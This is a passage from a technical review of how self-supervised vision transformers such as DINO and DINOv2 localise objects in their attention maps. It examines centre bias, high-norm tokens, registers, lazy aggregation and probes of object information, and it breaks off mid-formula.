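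## The view that the maps mark the main subject of a photograph, not objects

A sceptic can accept all the mask scores so far and still argue that the maps mark a photograph's main subject rather than objects. The 2021 attention test scores each head against a single foreground mask, and the foreground of an ImageNet photograph is usually one animal or thing near the middle. A network that only distinguishes the main subject from its surroundings could score as well as one that divides a scene into separate objects. On this view, DINO has mostly learned that photographers tend to put what interests them in the centre.

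### Figure, object and part

Separating figure from background sorts the patches into two sets. Separating objects requires a separate set for each object, even when two objects belong to the same class and touch. Separating parts divides each object further, for example a dog into a head, legs and a tail. Success at one of these tasks doesn't imply success at the others.

Take a photograph of two dogs of the same breed, one partly in front of the other. Of its 16 patches, 5 show the front dog, 3 the rear dog and 8 the lawn. If each mask consists of the patches with more than the average weight, three possible heads would get these IoU scores:

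| Where the head's weight goes | Both dogs as one foreground | Front dog | Rear dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over both dogs | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Evenly over the front dog | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| On the two faces, one patch each | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

The head that covers both dogs gets a perfect foreground score, but its map doesn't show where one dog ends and the other begins. Another head picks out only the front dog, but that dog is larger and fully visible, so it may be the main subject. To show that the network divides the scene into objects, a different head would have to cover only the rear dog, and the same would have to happen in many photographs.

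Localisation methods usually split a mask into connected regions and draw a box around one or more of them, as *Unsupervised Object Localization in the Era of Self-Supervised ViTs* describes. This doesn't separate overlapping dogs, which form a single region. It can also split one animal in two, like the bear behind a tree in Peruzzo and colleagues' example.

The attention formula shows what a head needs in order to separate the dogs. The ratio of its weights on patches i and j is

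aᵢ/aⱼ = exp(q·(kᵢ − kⱼ)/√d)

With d = 64, a difference of 16 between the two dot products makes this ratio e², or about 7.4. If the front dog's ear and the rear dog's ear have the same key, the ratio is 1 for every query, so the head can't favour one ear over the other. A class-token map can therefore separate the dogs only if their patch tokens already differ, either because the dogs look different or because the tokens also contain information about position. Even then, the map may not separate them, because the difference may not change the dot products with the class token's query.

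CorLoc, the usual score for boxes, hardly tests for this kind of division, because an image gets full credit if one box fits any one of its objects. *Toward unsupervised, multi-object discovery in large-scale image collections* (2020) gives object counts that average about 1.8 per image for a subset of VOC 2012 and 7.3 for a subset of COCO. Methods built on DINO predict an accurate box for about half of the COCO images, and in those images they have typically found one of several objects.

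Merging the masks of separate objects can even raise the CorLoc score. *Unsupervised Object Localization* (2022) evaluated FreeSOLO, which predicts a separate mask for each object, and got FreeSOLO's best CorLoc by fusing all its masks into one.

### A preference for the centre

Walmer and colleagues averaged each head's class-token map over 5,000 ImageNet photographs. In the middle and late layers of DINO and MoCo, the averages tend to be blobs in the centre, while those of MAE and BEiT are more varied. Walmer and colleagues think the blobs appear because these heads tend to follow the foreground object, which photographers usually place in the middle.

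But a head that attends to the centre regardless of what is there would produce the same average. Only photographs with an off-centre subject can distinguish such a head from one that attends to the subject. Nozawa and colleagues provide some evidence of a centre bias in DINOv2. They suspect that every head attends partly to the box in their photograph of doughnuts in front of a box because some of the box is visible in the middle. This is a guess about a single image, but their training experiments also suggest a centre bias.

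Their two added losses each start from a random box in the photograph and use only 5 of the student's 16 heads:

- The inside-focus loss uses the heads that attend most to the box. The student sees the whole photograph and has to match the teacher's output for the cropped box.
- The outside-focus loss uses the heads that attend most to the rest of the photograph. The student has to match the teacher's output for a version with the box blanked out.

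With the inside-focus loss alone, the masks became more accurate near the edges of the image and less accurate in the centre, as one would expect if the original heads favour the centre. The outside-focus loss alone improved the masks in a ring around the centre. Using both losses raised the IoU on VOC from 58.1 to 60.7 and avoided most of the drop in accuracy at the centre.

Each head also covered less of the image, though together the heads covered about as much as before. On a scale where 1 means perfectly even attention, the average entropy of a single head fell from 0.88 to 0.75, while the entropy of the attention averaged over all heads stayed at about 0.92. Nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet fell from 81.7 to 80.3 per cent. Nozawa and colleagues suggest that the original training suits ImageNet classification better because most ImageNet photographs have one dominant object near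 the centre.

No published study seems to report how a fixed central mask scores on the 2021 test, but a rough calculation shows how its score falls as the object moves off centre. Suppose the object is a square half as wide as the image, and the mask is a square of the same size in the centre. If the object is shifted sideways by a fraction t of the image's width, the mask scores

(0.5 − t)/(0.5 + t)

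This gives 0.67 for a shift of 0.1 and 0.43 for a shift of 0.2. The mask would match DINO's 45.9 if the object were a little less than a fifth of the image's width off centre. A fixed mask would do worse on real objects because they vary in size, but it could still explain a good part of DINO's lead over an untrained network. It can't easily explain DINO's lead over the supervised network, which trained on the same centred photographs.

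### Training on crowded scenes

If object-shaped attention depends on centred subjects, it should be worse in a network trained on images without them. For *Is ImageNet worth 1 video?*, Venkataramanan, Rizve and colleagues (2023) collected ten videos of one to three hours each, nine of them walks through cities and one a wildlife safari. The frames, which nobody had selected or labelled for training, contain many objects. The table shows scores on VOC 2012 for ViT-S/16 networks trained with DINO for 100 epochs.

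| Training images | Number of images (millions) | Jaccard index | CorLoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.28 | 44.5 | 59.6 |
| One walk through Venice | 0.2 | 43.8 | 51.2 |
| All ten videos | 1.5 | 42.9 | 55.8 |

The Jaccard index hardly changes, so photographs with one centred subject don't seem to be necessary. CorLoc falls by 8.4 points with the Venice video and by 3.8 with all ten videos. Part of the larger drop may be due to fewer and less varied images.

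Two details weaken this result. Venkataramanan and colleagues averaged the attention of all heads and kept 80 per cent of the weight, but they give no Jaccard scores for an untrained or supervised network under this rule. Five other self-supervised methods trained on the Venice video also score between 40.4 and 43.5, so the measure may not be very sensitive.

The training scenes may also have been less crowded than the videos. For their own method, Venkataramanan and colleagues took a 300 × 300-pixel piece from each frame before making the usual crops, because crops from a whole frame could show quite different things. If they did the same for DINO, it was often trained on a small piece of a street with only a few objects.

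DoRA, a method by Venkataramanan and colleagues, changes DINO to follow several objects through a video. It picks three attention heads at random and uses each head's map to average the patch queries of one frame into one vector per head. It then compares each vector with the patch keys of later frames to find the same object again. At this stage, the maps overlapped, and the researchers concluded that they didn't outline single objects. DoRA therefore adds a step that matches the three vectors to patches and gives each vector an equal total share, which separates the maps.

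The overlap supports the sceptic, although averaging the queries could have blurred a distinction that the original heads made. The scores also show that the foreground test is a poor measure of how well a model separates objects. On the Venice video, DoRA raises CorLoc by 5.0 points over DINO but the Jaccard index by only 0.2. Without the separation step, DoRA's CorLoc is only 0.9 points lower, so most of that gain doesn't depend on the step.

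In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2023) trained a ViT-B/14 with DINO on 194 hours of head-camera video from one child, recorded when the child was between 6 and 30 months old. The network's average attention maps follow objects less closely than those of a network trained on ImageNet, and respond more to backgrounds and contours. Networks trained on video from two other children produce similar maps.

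Orhan and Lake tested recognition of 50 everyday objects rather than scoring the maps as masks. They trained a classifier on images with six backgrounds and tested it on images with five new ones. The network trained on the child's video did worse than the ImageNet network, which fits the impression that it depends more on the background.

A lack of centred subjects may not explain why networks trained on the child's video have less object-centred attention. Orhan and Lake also found less object-centred attention in networks trained on random samples of 10 per cent and 1 per cent of ImageNet, even though these samples contain the same kind of photograph as the full dataset. They suggest that a network has to be trained on images of objects against many varied backgrounds before it learns to ignore the background.

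This would explain the smaller samples, but it fits less well with the Venice video, which has only 200,000 frames from one city. The child's video yields about 3.5 million frames, yet its maps appear worse. Image quality may matter, since the head-camera frames are 640 × 480 and often blurred by motion, while the city walks are in 4K. The difference could also come from judging one set of maps by eye and scoring the other. Orhan and Lake released their models, so someone could run the 2021 test on both.

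### Comparison with human gaze

People watching a film tend to look at the same things at the same time, so their gaze can be used to identify the main subject without relying on object outlines. Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa (2025), in *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers*, compared viewers' gaze with the attention of 36 small ViTs. They trained all of them on ImageNet, half with DINO and half with labels, with six networks of each type at each depth (4, 8 and 12 layers).

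The gaze recordings came from 104 people who had watched 77 seconds of film and television clips. Half had autism and half had typical development, with 27 adults and 25 children in each group. For each network, Yamamoto and colleagues treated the peak of a head's smoothed attention map as that head's gaze point. They calculated the median distance between the gaze points of every pair of viewers and used these distances to place people and heads in a common space, with typical human gaze at its centre.

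The five best heads of each 12-layer DINO network lay about as close to the centre as the adults with typical development. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.10), but this doesn't show that the two groups are the same. All other groups lay significantly farther out, and the supervised networks were farther from the centre than the DINO networks in all nine comparisons. In a second set of recordings, from 63 adults and 200 clips, the match was good for dramas with human actors, weaker for cartoons and weakest for nature films.

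Yamamoto and colleagues then took 144 heads from the layers of the 8- and 12-layer DINO networks that came closest to human gaze, and sorted them by the similarity of their maps. The heads fell into three groups:

| Group | Number of heads | Where attention goes |
|---|---|---|
| Face heads | 24 | Faces, especially the main character's |
| Body heads | 92 | Whole people, animals or other main objects, with sharp outlines |
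| Background heads | 28 | The surroundings, including the edges of walls and ceilings |

The face heads match human gaze most closely, but 92 per cent of their gaze points were on faces, compared with 65 per cent for the adults. In photographs of animals, the figure was 85 per cent.

These groups fit the sceptic's account fairly well. The body and background heads separate figure from background, and the face heads pick out a part. No group consists of heads that separate one person from another. But Yamamoto and colleagues sorted the heads by their average similarity over many frames, so they could have missed a head that separates people in only some scenes.

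A pure preference for the centre fits less well. In one clip of two boys talking, the adults' gaze switched between them four times. The face heads stayed mostly on the boy on the right, although the other boy was closer to the middle of the screen. The right-hand boy faced the camera, so his face appeared larger. The networks processed each frame separately, so they couldn't use movement to tell who was speaking. In this clip, at least, the heads seem to have followed the most prominent face rather than a fixed position.

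Yamamoto and colleagues attribute the focus on faces to the training photographs. An earlier version of their study, *Emergence of Human-Like Attention in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2024), reports that 98 of 1,000 random ImageNet images had a recognisable human face and another 388 had an animal with a recognisable head or face, nearly half in total. A yes-or-no feature carries the most information, one bit, when it is present in half of all images, so a network that maximises information should learn to detect faces.

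This argument is weaker than it looks. A feature present in 30 per cent of images carries 0.88 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a feature present in half of them, so plants or sky could be almost as useful. The supervised networks also trained on the same faces, yet their attention was more scattered.

### Grouping by similarity

In *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention*, Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023) argue that self-attention groups patches with similar features, whereas human attention selects what matters. This grouping could also explain why the maps might mark the main subject of a photograph rather than objects.

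According to Yamamoto and colleagues, Mehrani and Tsotsos base part of their case on the claim that ViTs show no pop-out, the effect that makes one red item stand out among many green ones. Mehrani and Tsotsos used supervised ViTs, whereas Yamamoto and colleagues tested their self-supervised DINO networks. They used five artificial images, each with an odd item that differed in colour, size, shape, orientation or hatching direction. The face and body heads highlighted the odd item in all five.

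But pop-out doesn't rule out grouping. A lone red item among green ones has a key unlike theirs, so it forms its own group, which a suitable query can select. *Perceptual Group Tokenizer* (2023) also closely relates self-attention to grouping. It describes a network built entirely from grouping operations, in which self-attention could arise as a special case.

A better test would vary the dogs' coloring. If heads group only by visible features, they should separate a black dog from a white one but merge two black dogs, and they might split a black-and-white dog in two. A network that represents objects should keep the black-and-white dog whole and separate the two black ones.

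### Do different heads find different objects?

Those who think the maps show objects can reply that each map comes from only one of several heads, and that DINO's heads often attend to different objects or parts. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) supports this with a system that examines an image one piece at a time. DINO's maps guided the system better overall than those of UNISAL, a network trained on human gaze, though they also led it to use more of the image. UNISAL's maps tend to have one smooth peak, while DINO's heads can highlight several separate regions at once. These regions could be different objects, or just parts of the same one.

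Averaging the attention heads loses the differences between them, which seems to matter less when a photograph has one large subject. *Talking to DINO* (2024), which matches text with image regions, tested several ways of summarising an image. A summary based on attention averaged over all heads improved the results only on PASCAL VOC, whose photographs mostly show large subjects in the foreground.

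Nozawa and colleagues measured how useful the differences between heads are when an image contains several objects. They searched a collection for images that match one object in a query photograph, using either all heads or only the two that attend most to a box around that object. They scored the searches by the average precision of the first 100 results.

| Network | Collection | All heads | Two heads chosen for the object |
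|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | COCO | 54.2 | 55.2 |
| DINOv2 | VOC | 72.8 | 74.2 |
| DINOv2 with both added losses | COCO | 52.7 | 55.9 |
| DINOv2 with both added losses | VOC | 72.4 | 75.8 |

Choosing heads for each object improves the original DINOv2 by only 1.0 to 1.4 points, compared with 3.2 to 3.4 after training with the added losses. So the differences between the original heads help only a little in isolating a given object. The test is also easier than separating two dogs, because a person has already drawn a box around the object.

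Small and partly hidden objects are harder to explain on this view. The 2021 maps highlighted a flag, and Venkataramanan and colleagues report that DoRA's attention seems to stay on particular objects even when something passes in front of them. But these are selected examples, and DoRA was trained to track objects. A fairer test would compare how often any head finds the small or partly hidden objects in a whole image collection with how often a random mask of the same size does.

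## Why attention moves to background patches, with and without labels

If labels draw a ViT's late-layer attention away from the object, a ViT trained without labels should keep its attention on it. This is the first prediction on which the four views differ. The original DINO does keep its attention on the object, but its successor DINOv2 doesn't, even though it also learns from images alone. DINOv2's class token gives large weights to a few patches of sky, wall or lawn, much as a supervised network's does.

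DINOv2 keeps DINO's self-distillation and adds iBOT's loss, which trains the student to predict the teacher's output for patches hidden from the student. It was trained on 142 million selected images. Its largest version has 1.1 billion parameters, about 13 times as many as ViT-B.

### High-norm tokens

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) examines why LOST, which finds objects by comparing patches, works badly on DINOv2. It traces the problem to patch tokens with unusually large norms, or lengths. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens have a norm below 100, but 2.37 per cent have a norm above 150, typically about ten times that of the others. These high-norm tokens coincide with the bright spots in the attention map. The paper also finds them in the label-trained DeiT-III and in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, but not in the original DINO.

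In the 40-layer DINOv2 model, high-norm tokens separate from the rest around layer 15, and only after the first third of training. Of six model sizes, only the three largest (ViT-L and above) have them. They mostly appear at patches that look very similar to their four neighbours. They are also more common near the edges of the image, which Darcet and colleagues think is because people put objects in the middle and leave plain background around them.

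Linear probes were trained on single tokens from the largest DINOv2 model to test what information these tokens contain. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| What the probe predicts | Class token | High-norm token | Ordinary patch token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch's own position | – | 22.8 | 41.7 |
| ImageNet class | 86.0 | 69.0 | 65.8 |
| Type of aircraft | 87.3 | 79.1 | 17.1 |
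| Model of car | 91.5 | 85.2 | 10.8 |

A classifier can therefore identify an aircraft from the token of an empty patch of sky almost as well as from the class token, but the patch token has lost much of the information about its position in the image. Darcet and colleagues infer that large, well-trained networks learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store and process information about the whole image.

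Darcet and colleagues saw no such artifacts in a ViT-L trained with MAE. They suspect this is because MAE's loss applies only to patches and doesn't require a summary of the image. If they are right, the artifacts come from training a model to summarize the image, with or without labels.

Labels may still cause high-norm tokens to appear in smaller models. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated much of the study on more models. They confirmed that DINO has no high-norm tokens, but found them in the small DeiT-III and the base OpenCLIP, well below the size at which DINOv2 develops them. The small DeiT-III and the small DINO are the closest match available, since they have the same architecture and were both trained on standard ImageNet. Only DeiT-III, which was trained with labels, has high-norm tokens. The two training recipes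 also differ in other ways, so this comparison only suggests that labels are responsible.

Their probes also show that high-norm tokens differ between models. In a medium-sized DeiT-III, as in DINOv2, these tokens predict the ImageNet class far better than ordinary ones (79.0 against 69.2 per cent). Unlike in DINOv2, they predict their own position about as well as ordinary tokens do (7.1 against 7.5 per cent), because even the ordinary tokens of that DeiT-III model contain little information about position.

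A fixed percentage cut-off can label tokens "high-norm" even when they don't form a separate group. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) selects the 2.37 per cent of tokens with the largest norms in layer 8 of DINOv2's small model, but Darcet and colleagues saw no separate high-norm group at that model size. When Baxevanakis and colleagues selected the 2 per cent of output tokens with the largest norms in the same model, those tokens predicted the class only slightly better than the rest (57.0 against 55.6 per cent).

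### Registers

Darcet and colleagues add a few extra tokens, called registers, to the input, where the network could store information about the whole image instead of using image patches. Like the class token, a register starts from a learned value and has no position in the image. The network discards the registers after the last layer. Four registers, the usual number, add less than 2 per cent to the computation.

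In models trained this way, the long vectors appear in the registers instead of the patches, and the attention maps look clean. One register is enough to remove the visible spots. The effect on LOST varies, as these CorLoc scores on VOC 2007 show.

| Model | Trained on | Without registers | With registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | Labels | 11.7 | 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | Captions | 38.8 | 37.1 |
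| DINOv2 | Images alone | 35.3 | 55.4 |
| DINO | Images alone | 61.9 | – |

DINOv2 gains 20.1 points but still scores below its much smaller predecessor. OpenCLIP doesn't improve, apparently because LOST used its value vectors, and the learned map that produces them already filters out the high-norm tokens.

The first and third rows matter most for the argument about labels because both models learned from the same images (ImageNet-22k, another name for ImageNet-21k). Both developed high-norm tokens, so these tokens can form without labels. But registers widen DINOv2's lead over DeiT-III from 23.6 to 28.3 points, so high-norm tokens are only part of what makes a label-trained network's patches bad for finding objects. The comparison is rough, since DINOv2 was the larger model here and LOST used different vectors from each.

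Retraining a large model to add registers is expensive. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found a way around it by looking for the source of the long vectors. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 they appear after the small per-token network of the sixth layer. Fewer than ten of its internal units, or neurons, are strongly active at these positions in image after image. (These per-token networks are also the part that Wróbel and colleagues retrained to repair DeiT-III's late attention.)

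These neurons determine where the long tokens appear. Jiang and colleagues take each neuron's highest activation in the image, copy it to a patch of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. A long token then appears at the chosen patch, and the class token's attention moves there too. If they copy the activations to an extra blank token instead, that token works as a register without any training. On DINOv2's ViT-L, this raises the LOST score from 32.2 to 53.8, close to the 56.2 of a model trained with registers, and leaves ImageNet accuracy at 86.3 per cent.

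They also used the neurons to show that a patch loses its content when it holds a high-norm token. A misleading word written on an object can make CLIP misidentify it, and did so 50.5 per cent of the time in their test set. This fell to 7.5 per cent when they moved the high-norm tokens onto the word, and to 7.6 per cent when they painted over the word instead.

It is harder to show that the network needs what these tokens store. When Jiang and colleagues silenced the neurons without providing a register, OpenCLIP's accuracy fell by about 20 per cent. But *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026) warns against this kind of test. Setting a register to zero gives the network a vector unlike any that occurred in training, and that alone does damage. In that study's tests, performance depended on the registers having plausible values, and hardly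 at all on whether those values were the right ones for the image.

The storage explanation therefore looks weaker than the probe results suggest, because a probe can show that information is present without showing that the network uses it. Registers and high-norm tokens may partly serve to absorb attention, since the weights in each head must sum to one even when the head has nothing useful to collect.

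### DINOv3 and the limits of registers

DINOv3, a 6.7-billion-parameter successor, trains with registers from the start and its patch norms stay stable, but its patch vectors still deteriorate. According to *DINOv3* (2025), classification improved throughout training, while segmentation from the patch vectors got worse after about 200,000 steps and eventually fell below its early level. Over the same period, the patch vectors grew more similar to the class token, and patches began to match unrelated parts of the image.

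The remedy is a loss called Gram anchoring. It takes an early copy of the network, from before the decline, and requires the current network to keep the same pattern of similarities between patches:

L = ‖XₛXₛᵀ − X_GX_Gᵀ‖²

Xₛ holds the current patch vectors as rows, each scaled to length 1, and X_G holds those of the early copy. Each product is a table of the cosine similarities between all pairs of patches. If two patches of a dog had a similarity of 0.9 early on and have 0.4 now, each of their two entries in the table adds 0.5², or 0.25, to the loss. If all the vectors rotate together, no similarity changes and the loss stays at zero, so the network can still learn new features as long as it keeps the grouping of patches.

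This loss took effect only after a million training steps, and it repaired the patches within about 10,000 more. On ADE20k, a segmentation benchmark, the score rose from 50.3 to 53.6, and to 55.7 when the early copy processed images at double resolution. ImageNet accuracy fell from 88.2 to 88.0 per cent.

These scores measure patch vectors, not class-token attention, but they show that information about the whole image can spread into the patches without labels or high norms. This suggests that the high norms are a symptom.

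### Lazy aggregation

Shi and colleagues call the underlying problem lazy aggregation. They trace it to the combination of training on a single target per image, which gives the network no information about which patches matter, and global attention, which lets any patch take in information from any other. Most patches of a typical photograph show background, so the easiest way to reduce the loss, they argue, is to let the object's meaning spread into those patches and summarise the image from there. Labels, captions and self-distillation should all have this effect.

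Shi and colleagues draw their main evidence from the Patch Score, the cosine similarity between each patch and the class token. In a supervised ViT-B/16, the highest-scoring patches are mostly background. The researchers removed patches from the input image in order of score. Removing the top-scoring half, or even the top 70 per cent, did not lower accuracy and sometimes raised it, by up to 1.2 points. Removing the lowest-scoring 70 per cent lowered it by up to 60 points.

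Accuracy doesn't fall when the patches that most resemble the class token are removed, so the network can do without their pixels. Their resemblance to the class token must come from somewhere else in the image, presumably the object. But the test doesn't show that the class token relies on these patches. If it summarised the image from them, one might expect accuracy to fall without them. Perhaps the network uses them when they are present and manages without them when they are absent. Blocking the class token's attention to them in the late layers, with the image left intact, would test whether it uses them when they are present.

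Shi and colleagues then changed each of the two supposed causes and measured Point-in-Box, the share of images whose top-scoring patch lies inside the object's bounding box.

| Change to a label-trained ViT | Point-in-Box | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, 16-pixel patches | 44 | 62 |
| ViT-B, 28-pixel patches | 52 | 55 |
| ViT-S, global attention | 50.1 | 72.3 |
| ViT-S, local windows in 4 layers | 52.1 | 71.7 |
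| ViT-S, local windows in all layers | 59.8 | 63.9 |

The window experiment supports the claim about global attention reasonably well, since Point-in-Box rises as patches attend over a shorter range. Larger patches are an odder way to test the effect of image-level training. Shi and colleagues chose them because they cut the share of background tokens by about 10 per cent, but the network still gets one label per image. The result does fit the cleaner attention in late layers that Walmer and colleagues saw in a CLIP model with 32-pixel patches.

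Their remedy, LaSt-ViT, changes how the network forms its summary. It smooths each patch vector x along its list of numbers to get x̂, and gives every number a stability score:

Sᵢⱼ = x̂ᵢⱼ / (|x̂ᵢⱼ − xᵢⱼ| + ε)

for patch i and position j in the vector. Entry j of the class token is then the average of xᵢⱼ over the K patches with the highest scores. The idea is that object patches change less under smoothing. This is an odd assumption, because the order of the numbers in a ViT's vectors is arbitrary to begin with, though training with this rule could give the order a meaning.

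The selection probably matters more than the smoothing. On VOC segmentation, a CLIP-style model scored 10.7 with ordinary attention pooling and 75.9 with LaSt-ViT. Taking the largest value at each position gave 71.9, while averaging all the patches (K = 196) gave 13.5. LaSt-ViT did not lower ImageNet accuracy, which was 56.2 per cent, compared with 55.8 for attention pooling.

The next table gives mask scores on VOC 2012, with masks made from Patch Scores.

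| Model | Usual class token | LaSt-ViT |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, labels | 22.3 | 32.8 |
| ViT-S/16, labels | 29.5 | 41.9 |
| ViT-S/16, DINO | 47.7 | 55.1 |

Shi and colleagues compare the supervised model's 41.9 with LaSt-ViT to DINO's original 47.7 and conclude that such masks aren't exclusive to self-supervised training. That conclusion is fair, but LaSt-ViT improves DINO too. Applying it to both models narrows DINO's lead only from 18.2 points to 13.2. Lazy aggregation could explain why both kinds of network improve, but it doesn't explain most of the difference between them.

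### Does object information reach the background?

Lazy aggregation requires the object's meaning to spread into background patches, and two studies of DINOv2 looked for this more directly. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, broke the tokens of a DINOv2 model with registers into combinations of 32,000 learned patterns. A linear classifier trained on these tokens relied heavily on patterns they call "Elsewhere", which are active all over an image except on the object. Background patches therefore contain information about which object is present, even in a model with registers that was trained without labels. Patterns found only in registers represented properties of the whole scene, such as lighting or motion blur.

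Kumar and Jain (2026), in *Object Context Leaves a Halo*, measured how much a background patch depends on its surroundings. They ran the same patch through the network twice, once in the whole photograph and once in a crop that left its pixels unchanged, and computed how far its vector moved:

s = 1 − cos(vector in photograph, vector in crop)

In all four DINOv2 models tested, background within 4 to 16 pixels of an object moved more than background at least 64 pixels away. This difference peaked at 32 to 67 per cent in the middle layers and had mostly disappeared or reversed by the last layer.

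Most of this excess reflected position in the image. VOC objects tend to sit near the centre, so the background beside them does too. When Kumar and Jain compared background near objects with background far from them at the same image positions, the excess vanished in the two models without registers. In the two with registers, 8 and 20 per cent of it remained.

They suggest that high-norm tokens hide the effect in the models without registers, but acknowledge that they haven't tested this. The explanation seems unlikely, because these were small and base models, and Darcet and colleagues found no high-norm tokens in DINOv2 at those sizes. The remaining halo also ends at about 16 pixels, little more than the width of one 14-pixel patch, and the nearest background patches can include some pixels of the object. Lazy aggregation requires information to travel much further, into empty sky and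 the corners of the frame, so the halo is only weak evidence for it.

### Why DINO scores so low on Point-in-Box

One of Shi and colleagues' results suggests that DINO's attention also moves to background patches. On Point-in-Box, DINO leads the supervised ViT by only 45.3 to 42.7, compared with 45.9 to 27.3 in the 2021 attention test.

Part of the explanation is that the two measures compare different vectors. Attention in the last layer applies learned query and key maps to the vectors that enter the layer, while the Patch Score directly compares the vectors that leave it. The class token can therefore resemble the background and still collect its information mainly from the object. For example, suppose the class token and a background patch are both (1, 0), and an object patch is (0, 1). The class token's cosine similarity is 1 with the background patch and 0 with the object patch. But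 if the query map turns the class token's (1, 0) into (0, 3) and the key map changes nothing, the dot products are 0 for the background patch and 3 for the object patch. Leaving out the division by √d, the object patch then gets e³, or about 20, times as much attention as the background patch.

Another reason to distrust Patch Scores for these networks is that nothing uses the last layer's output patch vectors when the loss depends only on the class token, as in DINO and most supervised ViTs. Training shapes these vectors only as a side effect, through the weights they share with the class token.

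Convolutional networks don't have this problem, because their summary is the average of the patch vectors. They score 68.4 with labels and 71.1 with DINO. LaSt-ViT also builds its class token from patch vectors, and it raises the supervised ViT to 55.1 and DINO to 69.7. The gap between these two grows from under 3 points to 14.6. So the earlier near-tie was probably due more to unused patch vectors than to how well DINO represents objects, and self-supervised training has a clear advantage once the class token uses those vectors.

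Registers remove the high norms but slightly lower the supervised ViT's score, from 42.7 to 41.5 per cent. The model's score also hardly changes during training, from about 42 to 44 per cent, while accuracy climbs. Shi and colleagues read this as a bias towards the background that is present from the start. It could also mean that the score is near chance throughout. If the boxes cover two fifths of the image on average, a random patch would score 40 per cent.

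### Patches that read the class token

The explanations so far concern where the class token gets its information. Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, examine how information flows from the class token to the patches. In a standard ViT, patches attend to the class token just as it attends to them, so each layer can add a little of the class token's summary of the image to every patch.

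Across 100 photographs, the affected patches in DINOv2's 24-layer ViT-L begin to attend strongly to the class token around layers 13 to 15, where the attention weight peaks at 0.40. Their norms rise sharply from about layer 17. The class token starts to attend heavily to them only around layers 18 to 20. The patches have therefore already taken in the class token's summary of the image when the class token begins to collect that information back from them.

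Ma and colleagues tested whether the first step causes the others by capping the weight that any patch can give the class token and scaling up that patch's other weights to compensate. With a cap of 0.1, a patch that gave the class token 0.40 now gives it 0.10, and its other weights grow by half.

| Cap | Norm of affected patches | Class token's attention to them | Its attention to object patches |
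|---|---|---|---|
| None | 523 | 0.286 | 0.415 |
| 0.3 | 354 | 0.247 | 0.410 |
| 0.1 | 173 | 0.139 | 0.450 |
| 0 | 124 | 0.115 | 0.450 |

The intervention doesn't directly alter the class token's attention, but its attention to the affected patches falls by 60 per cent. The norms of object patches barely change. Some of the fall in attention is expected, because Ma and colleagues picked these patches for their extreme weights, and almost any disturbance would make them less extreme. This selection can't explain a steady 76 per cent drop in norm. Capping attention to another token by the same amount would have been a good control.

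The measurements also explain why Baxevanakis and colleagues saw bright spots in this model's last attention map but no matching high norms in its output, which led them to conclude that the two are separate phenomena. Ma and colleagues report that norms in this model drop sharply in the final layer, so a token can have a very high norm when it enters the last attention step and an ordinary one when it leaves the network.

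The mechanism accounts for more of the effect in some models than in others. Completely blocking the pathway cuts the norms by 89 per cent in the largest DINOv2 but by only 18 per cent in OpenCLIP, where most of the excess norm must have another source. The neurons that Jiang and colleagues found are an obvious candidate.

It is less clear than the pictures suggest that these repairs give better object masks. Jiang et al. and Ma et al. both scored DINOv2's last-layer attention, averaged over heads, on the ImageNet photographs that Chefer et al. had used. The table gives mean IoU.

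| Version of DINOv2 | ViT-L (Jiang) | ViT-L (Ma) | Largest model (Ma) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.3 | 55.2 | 47.4 |
| Trained with registers | 33.9 | 52.0 | 61.4 |
| Register added after training | 38.9 | 64.6 | 50.5 |
| Patches can't read the class token | – | 59.3 | 59.9 |
| The same, with corrected value maps | – | 61.3 | 68.3 |

The two studies' scores for the same original model differ by 17 points, so they must have processed the images or the maps differently. Adding a register after training improves the score by 0.6 points in one study and 9.4 in the other. In both studies, the ViT-L trained with registers scores worse than the one without, despite its cleaner maps, but registers help the largest model a great deal. Removing a few bright spots evidently makes a map easier to look at, but it doesn't necessarily make the map fit the object better.

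Ma and colleagues studied only finished models and tested none trained on class labels, so we don't yet know whether the same loop explains the poor late attention of supervised ViTs. CaiT, a supervised design from 2021, could help test this. It keeps the class token out of the early layers and lets it collect information from the patches only at the end, so the patches never read it. If CaiT's late attention stays on the object, the drift in ordinary supervised ViTs arises because their patches can read the class token, and training on labels merely makes use of that pathway. If its attention still drifts to the background, the labels explanation regains much of the support it lost because of DINOv2.

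## Whether differently trained models share the same object information

Two networks with very different attention maps may still contain the same information about which patches form an object. This is the second point on which the four views differ. If a network learns about objects only when trained without labels, the patch tokens of a supervised ViT should contain little object information. If training with labels only degrades attention in the late layers, the information should be present in the middle layers. If the architecture is enough, almost any trained ViT should have it. And if the maps mark only the main subject, a network could separate that subject from its surroundings without being able to tell which patches belong to which of two dogs.

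### A probe for pairs of patches

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, looked for this information with a probe, a small classifier trained on the vectors of a frozen network. The probe takes two patch tokens from the same layer, x and y, and estimates the probability that they belong to the same object:

P(same) = σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b)

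Here σ converts any number into a probability, and b is a learned constant. W₁ and W₂ are matrices with far fewer rows than a token has entries. W₂ is a copy of W₁ with the signs of some rows reversed, which makes the result independent of the order of the two patches. The formula then becomes

P(same) = σ(Σₘ sₘ(wₘ·x)(wₘ·y) + b), with each sₘ either 1 or −1

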